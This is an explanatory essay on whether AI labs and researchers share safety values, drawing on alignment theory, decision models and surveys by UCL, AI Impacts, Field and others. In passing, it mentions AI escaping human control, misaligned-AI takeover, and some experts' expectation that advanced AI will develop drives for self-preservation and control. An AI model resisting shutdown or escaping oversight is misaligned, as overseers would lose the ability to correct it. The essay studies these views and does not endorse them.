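# Do AI researchers and developers share the same values on safety?

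## What would it mean for AI developers to share values?

A small number of companies, known in the field as frontier AI companies or labs, train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build similar models. The labs compete for customers, staff and computing power, yet their leaders often talk about safety in similar terms. People also move between them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Some plans for managing dangerous AI depend on this common ground because they require rivals to share warnings, keep to similar limits or slow down together.

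"AI safety" is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by escaping human control. "AI alignment" is the narrower technical problem of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A model can be aligned with its user but unsafe, for example if it helps a terrorist design a virus as he asked. The worst outcomes that safety researchers discuss are called existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power over the future.

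People also call each other "aligned." OpenAI, for example, promised in its charter to help a "value-aligned" rival that got close to human-level AI first. "Shared values" is a clearer term for this kind of agreement. People share values when they agree on which outcomes matter and how much each matters relative to the others.

People at an AI lab see and decide different things depending on their jobs. Most research scientists and engineers work on making models more capable. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how to align them, and build monitoring meant to catch failures. Executives allocate computing power, decide when to release models, and answer to boards and investors. University researchers and independent safety groups can criticise all of this, but they don't decide whether a model is released.

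Safety work is hard to separate from product work. To align the early chatbots, companies had people (or another AI) compare pairs of answers, then trained the model towards the preferred ones. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, objects that this is also an excellent way to build something customers will pay for.

### Whose goals does an aligned system serve?

The usual definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

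Two of their examples show the difference. Ted builds a tool to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The tool picks up on names, addresses and schools instead, and its hiring decisions are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it works. He then learns that it is increasing political polarisation, but leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so the failure is social, and aligning it more closely with his goals would not fix it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, an effect on other people who never agreed to it and get no compensation.

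Developers' own goals matter because, even if technical researchers succeed completely and a lab can make a very powerful model do whatever the lab wants, what the rest of the world gets depends heavily on what the lab wants. Korinek and Balwit grant that a perfect altruist in charge would close the gap between the lab's goals and society's, since a perfect altruist already gives everyone's welfare full weight. But if the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, or society changes its mind, the altruist becomes a dictator. Two labs could also each be led by a sincere altruist and still disagree about what society prefers.

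They also consider two fiercely competing corporations. Each one's AI serves its own workers, shareholders and suppliers while taking customers from the other, and most societies allow that. Larger groups agree on less, they argue, though a few points have near-universal support worldwide, including basic safety measures to avoid human extinction. That is a real shared goal but an undemanding one, since people can all oppose extinction and still disagree about every decision that might lead to it.

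A lab also doesn't have a single set of values. An essayist in The Gradient doubts that most people at OpenAI are there only to get rich, but argues that an organisation's objectives are distinct from those of its members, and that revenue will always be at least one factor in its decisions. Whether two labs share values may therefore have different answers for their safety staff, their executives, and the companies themselves, judged by what they do.

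### Five kinds of agreement

"Being aligned with one another" can mean agreeing on at least four things. People agree on ends when they want the same outcomes, such as human survival, cures for disease, or power that stays widely distributed. They agree on weights when they would also make the same trade-offs between those outcomes, such as how many years of slower medical progress to accept for a given reduction in extinction risk. They agree on facts when they share beliefs about what is true now, what will happen, and what causes what. They agree on policy when they agree on what to do, such as whether to pause, publish, or release.

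Developers who agree about safety may still differ in their willingness to bear its costs themselves. Two executives may both think the world should accept slower progress for the sake of safety, but only one of them would accept it if her own company lost sales.

A standard model of choice shows why these come apart. For each option, list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability under that option, and add up:

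Expected value of an option = Σ (probability of outcome, given the option) × (value of outcome)

The chooser then adopts the option with the highest total as her policy. Her ends and the weights she gives them determine the values, and her beliefs determine the probabilities. Reluctance to make sacrifices affects the choice when she acts on private values that include a salary or a share price, instead of the values she would defend in public.

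People who share only their values, or only their probability estimates, may choose differently. People who share neither may still make the same choice, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, discussed as a problem for the rule that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. For example, two people might both back a licensing law for AI companies. One wants power over AI spread widely and believes that licences will restrain the largest companies. The other wants it held by a few careful people or organisations and believes that licences will drive out small firms. At least one of them is wrong about the law, so their agreement is unlikely to last once it takes effect. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argued that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs.

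### Same values, opposite careers

Take two researchers who value human survival equally and care about nothing else in the decision. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% as things stand. One thinks that joining a careful lab would cut it to 15%, because the lab would develop safety methods that others copy. The other thinks that joining would raise it to 25%, because a stronger lab makes its rivals hurry. (Five points is far more than one career could plausibly move, so read it as the effect of many people making the same choice.)

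Two researchers both score survival as 1 and catastrophe as 0, and both put the chance of survival at 80% if they don't join the lab. The first thinks joining would raise it to 85% and signs the contract. The second thinks joining would lower it to 75%, so turns the contract down and may start campaigning against the lab.

If both sides valued survival ten times as much, the gain one expects and the loss the other expects would also be ten times as large, so they would disagree more strongly. Evidence about how careful labs affect everyone else could bring them closer to agreement.

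A similar dispute arose in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He put a double-digit probability on advanced AI destroying humanity's entire future, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He took the job because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation. He thought the useful things a lab can do, such as sharing alignment research and evidence of danger, outweighed its contribution to the AI race, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. One commenter thought the post read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

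Carlsmith also argued that Anthropic's overall effect did not settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm. He and his critics could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree on whether it is permissible to work there.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024), describes an attempt to resolve such a disagreement through discussion. Of the 22 participants, half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records at prediction, and half were experts worried about AI. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two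 groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

One of the sceptics wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both risks were far too high. That participant could have joined the worried group in supporting a safety law without changing their own forecast.

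In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of disagreement in public talk about AI. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said into separate premises, then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that clashed. They called a clash a "root" disagreement if it did not depend on another clash. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts, and 11.1% were about values.

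Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But they disagree about how gradually AI will advance and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can permanently control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

This is decent evidence that people on opposite sides of the debate want many of the same things, but it is limited as evidence about developers. Podcast guests are not a sample of lab staff, and speakers tend to leave their values unsaid, so the software had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. People who share a horror of extinction agree on ends, but they can still have very different views about how much anyone should give up to make extinction slightly less likely.

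### Same beliefs, different prices

Now suppose two people have identical beliefs. Both think that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. They differ in how bad they consider the delay itself. One considers it as bad as losing 0.5% of the value of a good future, and the other considers it as bad as losing 2%.

If a good future without delay is worth 1, building on schedule is worth 0.90 to both people. Delay gives a 91% chance of a good future, which the first person values at 0.995 and the second at 0.98. Delay is therefore worth about 0.905 to her (0.91 × 0.995) and about 0.892 to him (0.91 × 0.98), so she would delay and he would not. The two options would be equally good for someone who thinks delay makes a good future about 1.1% less valuable.

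How sensible people weigh a year's delay depends a lot on whose lives they count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered a total utilitarian, who adds up the welfare of everyone who might ever live. For such a person, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future could be so long and so populous. A one-year delay would lose at most about a billionth of the future's value, so both people in the example would wait. The choice is harder for a "person-affecting" utilitarian, whose obligations run mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, because people alive today are dying and moving faster might save some of them.

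Much later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined only that second view, leaving the interests of possible future generations for other work. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on risky surgery. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would keep death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%, since (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. When he adds the option of waiting for safety research, a delay is often better, but usually one of less than ten years.

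At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during the year's delay in the example, a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Someone who counted only the living, and expected a good outcome to save them all, would narrowly accept the delay, since 0.8% is below 1.1%. If the year improved safety by only half a percentage point, she would refuse.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the accelerationist position he found in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and said he was shocked to read it from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Others want a delay far longer than a year. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose staff include a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

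In practice, how people weigh a year of delay is seldom purely a matter of values. It usually also depends on guesses about how quickly AI would cure diseases, or what a less careful rival would do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a modelling paper, also accounts for the danger that a lab's existing capabilities continue to pose during a pause. In its model, a month of delay is worth taking only when the protection it gives later development exceeds the exposure it adds.

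If two people agree on the facts but disagree about how much to give up for safety, more data may not help them. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he held that people who agree completely on the facts may still have an ethical dispute.

### What people promise and what they give up

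A stated commitment is a goal or promise that a person or company has published, such as a charter, a pledge or a safety framework. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A revealed priority is what a person or company puts first when goals conflict, judged from how they use money, computing power, staff and time. Without a conflict, those choices reveal very little about priorities. A lab therefore reveals much more by holding back a finished model for three months while a rival takes its customers than by paying for safety research out of spare cash.

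It is hard to infer people's values from their conduct. Korinek and Balwit note that in principle fully specified goals determine actions, and an observer can infer the goals from the actions. They add that human goals compete with each other and shift over time, which makes the inference unreliable in practice. The two researchers choosing careers show a further problem. An onlooker who saw one join the lab and the other denounce it might wrongly conclude that only one of them cared about survival.

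A company may release a model quickly because its executives put little weight on safety, because they think the model is harmless, or because they fear that a less careful competitor will get there first. Theorists have modelled this last situation as a race. Outsiders can tell these reasons apart only if they know what the executives believed at the time, which is why internal test results and risk estimates are valuable. If a company's own staff rated the danger as high and the company released the model anyway, optimism can't explain the decision.

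Each kind of agreement therefore calls for different evidence.

| Agreement on | Evidence that could bear on it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Charters, interviews, general survey questions | Almost everyone endorses survival and broad benefit, and saying so is free |
| Weights | Survey questions that force a trade, such as years of delay against points of risk; budgets | Answers also reflect beliefs about what delay or spending would achieve |
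| Facts | Probability forecasts, internal risk estimates, structured debates | People may define "catastrophe" differently or defer to their colleagues |
| Policies | Open letters, votes, lobbying on particular bills | Signatories may have incompatible reasons |
| Bearing costs | Postponed releases, lost revenue, resignations, forfeited shares | Costly tests are rare, and outsiders seldom know which options a company turned down |

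The last row is the hardest to fill in ahead of time, because a developer can make a commitment sincerely and still abandon it when keeping it requires a greater sacrifice. Carlsmith thinks something like this happened at Anthropic, which he says made sacrifices in its early years to avoid pushing the frontier of AI capability but later pushed it anyway. He calls the early reticence genuine but "defeasible", and distinguishes the later change from a broken promise, though he allows that some early investors may have understood the reticence as a promise.

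He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, and he admits that owning shares in the company could make an employee less inclined to push the company to do so. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

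## What do AI researchers as a whole want and fear?

Most AI researchers work at universities, government institutes and smaller firms rather than at frontier AI companies. Most evidence about their opinions comes from surveys of people who publish papers.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these surveys. A team at University College London (UCL) gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, and it analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. Four in five were men. They worked in at least 92 countries, most often the United States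 (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), though the team offered the survey only in English.

These researchers were more positive about AI than the British public. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. In addition, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is rough because it is between specialists worldwide and the population of one country, but the British researchers in the sample answered much like the others.

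The 87% includes people, possibly many, who think AI has enormous benefits and equally enormous risks. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, the largest group (40.9%) was "ambivalent", meaning they saw a lot of both, compared with 21.2% of the public. The scientists were also much more likely than the public to be simply positive (20.6% against 4.4%).

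Researchers and the public disagree less about harms. When the UCL team offered a list of possible harms, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

### What worries them most

The UCL team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, putting some replies in two or three, and found that no worry came close to dominating.

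| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the replies were sorted into categories. Someone who feared AI that nobody can control may have been counted under "alignment and control", and someone who feared people losing their say over the future may have been counted under "disempowerment". Adding those two categories to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, since some replies may have fallen into more than one category. That is about the same share as named misinformation, but more than nine in ten researchers still named something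 else.

Nearly a quarter of the replies were about what people do with AI, such as using it for crime, using it badly or trusting it too much. One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed people who deploy much stupider AI for their own benefit.

Women were about twice as likely as men to mention bias (8% against 4%), and they agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Differences between sectors were small. Industry researchers mentioned hype and jobs a little more often than others, hardly ever mentioned the environment, and were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. But they were nearly as likely as academics (43% against 47%) to think AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images.

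People's main worries about AI varied more with what they expected from it than with where they worked. About half of the sample (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

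They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the same forecast is associated with both more fear and more support for speed, though perhaps in different people. Across the whole sample, four in ten disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Some of their other wishes would be awkward for the labs. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open-source (roughly, free for anyone to download and modify). Two thirds thought people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. The team first published its results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), whose first finding was that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

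### How 3% and 5% can both be right

People often compare the UCL result with a figure from AI Impacts, a research group. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The respondents' median estimate was a 5% probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

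*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the same question, among the 1,321 people who received that version. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The two surveys' results can both be right because UCL and AI Impacts asked different questions. UCL asked people to pick their biggest worry, and few picked existential risk. AI Impacts asked how likely one particular outcome is, and found that the typical researcher takes existential risk seriously.

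The share of researchers who name extinction as their main worry can't be worked out from the median probability they give it, or vice versa. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are all certain that criminals will use AI for fraud this year. If fraud is what bothers them day to day, none will name extinction as their main worry, but their median probability will still be 5%. If, in another group of a hundred, three think about extinction constantly and 97 consider it impossible, 3% would name it as their main worry and the median probability would be zero.

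The combination is still odd. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more harm than fraud or fake news is likely to cause. Someone who ranked worries by probability times harm would almost certainly put extinction first.

Perhaps many researchers don't hold their 5% estimate with much conviction. Or they may have read "disempowerment" as something milder than extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) acknowledges this possibility because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Researchers may also worry most about near-term harms they can do something about. Or they may care less about the distant future than about people being cheated now. Only that last explanation is a difference in values, and neither survey can separate it from the others.

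O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% figure a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology". Their data show that extinction isn't most AI researchers' main worry. But the team never asked how likely extinction was, so the data don't show that researchers think it negligible. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says it valued the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, rather than as predictions.

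### The argument over wording

Some of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey objected to being asked for a probability at all. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered but later regretted it, because the survey included no explanation of how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

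Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally that treating researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In the *FAQ*, she says that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. She also says that funding for this work has been easy to find, leaving little reason to please anyone in particular.

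AI Impacts' own results show that wording matters. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for both the version about AI advances in general and the version about advances within the next 100 years. It was 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent as forecasts, because AI can't be more likely to destroy humanity in one particular way than in any way at all.

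A forecasting study from 2023 found a far larger effect. Its organisers gave some people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, nobody has replicated this effect, and that a person who really meant 0.0001% would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. That is a fair reply, but AI Impacts itself says that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that people should treat them as rough estimates. The 5% figure is good evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the risk, but not that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

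### More safety research, at whose expense?

Surveys have found that most AI researchers want safety to have a higher priority. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two top machine-learning conferences in September and October 2019, and 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. In a similar 2016 survey the figure was 49%, though the two teams defined safety differently, which may explain some of the rise. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority.

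Researchers do agree on this, but agreeing commits them to very little. Zhang and colleagues described safety research as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. That is close to direct alignment, which a company would want even if it cared only about sales. They also asked the question without mentioning what should get less money or time in exchange.

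The AAAI came closer to asking about a trade-off in a survey of 475 of its members, published in March 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The wording probably favored the first option, though, because it's hard to object to an "acceptable" balance.

Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person deciding to fire. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. A majority, 58%, strongly opposed other researchers working on these weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

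Saying you would resign is easier than resigning, so the true number of resignations would surely be lower. Still, such a question can reveal how much someone cares, and the surveys of AI researchers include no equally direct question about existential risk.

The same researchers had little trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked, Chinese technology companies or Facebook (now Meta) to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most other Western technology companies and trusted scientific organisations more than any other group. The American public, by contrast, ranked the US military among the most trustworthy organisations. Of the researchers, 59% thought institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it.

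### Tools and agents

People can agree that safety matters and still have very different dangers in mind. Field (2025) studied the beliefs behind these differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked 111 people, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and checked which answers tended to go together.

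The researchers' answers formed two clusters. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many researchers hold a mixture of the two views.

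On this account, the main disagreement is about what future AI will be like, which is a question of fact. If AI is a tool, the danger comes from whoever uses it, so malicious use is the sensible thing to worry about. If AI is more like an agent, the danger remains even when everyone using it has good intentions.

Field also tested how much respondents knew about the ideas that safety researchers use. He found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the claim that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The same was true of 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and of 33% for the alignment problem itself.

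Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

One reason to doubt this is that people who find the whole subject implausible are less likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The links were also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

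Field ran an experiment in which each participant read a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A five-minute passage is a weak test of what a good course on AI safety could do, but the result doesn't suggest that a single explanation would change sceptics' minds.

The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields.

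In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' attention, and holding both is probably common. When asked whether people overstate the risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, so their average could easily be off.

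### Who didn't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and AI researchers are no exception.

| Survey | When people answered | Responses analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Field | By early 2025 | 111 | About 10% |
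| Bao, Calice and Brossard | By October 2025 | 2,352 | 8% |

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. Its size depends on the response rate and on how different the two groups are:

Bias = (1 − response rate) × (average among those who answered − average among those who didn't)

A low response rate does not bias a survey if nonrespondents hold the same views as respondents. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety. If only 50% of nonrespondents agreed, the bias would be 0.83 (the share who did not respond) × 18, or about 15 percentage points, and the true figure would be 53%. The majority would disappear only if fewer than about 46% of nonrespondents agreed.

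UCL's low figure for existential risk is more robust. If the people who worry most about extinction were only half as likely as others to reply, the true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still a minority.

With a highly self-selected group, though, the error can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard University event on the subject, where the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers. Some of that gap comes from the different population, slightly different wording and a later date, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample.

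AI Impacts tried to avoid this kind of problem. It wrote to around 20,000 authors individually, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, offered payment and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions mentioned extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at people who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they can't have taken part because of a strong interest in the subject.

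This is a convincing answer to the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. But people who could barely remember thinking about the question gave the same number as the whole group, so the 5% may mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows". It is some reassurance that, according to AI Impacts, respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

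The check also can't detect sceptics who chose not to take part, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts thinks they are few, but there is little evidence. AI Impacts asked people who declined its 2024 survey for their reasons, and only 12 replied. Two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research, like campaigns to slow AI down.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email. Zhang and colleagues had found some support for that in their 2019 survey. Their respondents had weaker citation records than the people who didn't reply and were more likely to be academics. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences,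 whose authors might well have ranked the risks differently.

AI Impacts and UCL, which ran the two biggest surveys, also give different figures for UCL's response rate. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% with 4% for UCL, while UCL reports 7.6%. The 7.6% covers everyone who started UCL's survey, and the 4% covers only the responses that UCL analysed. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered any response, so the fairer comparison is with 7.6%. AI Impacts' rate is still about twice as high, and unlike UCL it paid people to take part.

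We can learn little about the frontier labs from these samples. Zhang and colleagues warn that surveying conference authors may miss industry researchers who build products, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect it to get harder to hear from researchers as secretive companies take over more of the field. Interviews are a better source for the views of people inside the labs.

### Answers from before 2025

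The figures from UCL, AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues all predate the advances and security incidents of 2025 and 2026, and those from Field and the AAAI date from early 2025 at the latest. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. In the AAAI survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These opinions rest on forecasts, so they are probably the most out of date. Opposition to autonomous weapons and the belief that creators should control their own work depend less on how capable the latest models are.

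AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and its blog had nothing newer in January 2026.

How much people fear AI also depends on how fast they expect it to improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts, rather than a sample of authors, predicted about five times as much risk of a deadly AI catastrophe under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk would be higher because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of the world's population. If researchers generally also see more risk in faster progress, the faster progress since 2024 should have made them more worried without any change in their values.

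AI researchers may have become more cautious about AI development since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in November 2026 in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2024, only four in ten of UCL's respondents rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, a much milder position. This looks like a large shift, though a different mix of respondents could produce the same gap.

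## Do researchers who specialise in AI safety agree with one another?

People who work on AI safety full-time disagree widely about how great the danger is and are split on some basic questions about what to do, even though they read much of the same literature and many of them know each other. They do tend to be far more worried than AI researchers in general, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment is about 5%.

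The most recent figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders of the field. In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers asked attendees about risk, timing and priorities, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people answered 70% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, about the same as the typical AI researcher's, and the highest was 95%.

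Some of this spread comes from attendees understanding "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

Attendees agreed more about when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median attendee saw a 50% chance of it by 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Much of the rest may come from disagreement about alignment. In memos for the summit, some attendees argued that alignment could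 be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in a way that would threaten human survival if the models were more capable.

### How they would divide resources

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The clearest preference was for more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59, 43 wanted more of this, and the average score was +0.78. Work on making the future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Work on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most associated with the field, averaged −0.14.

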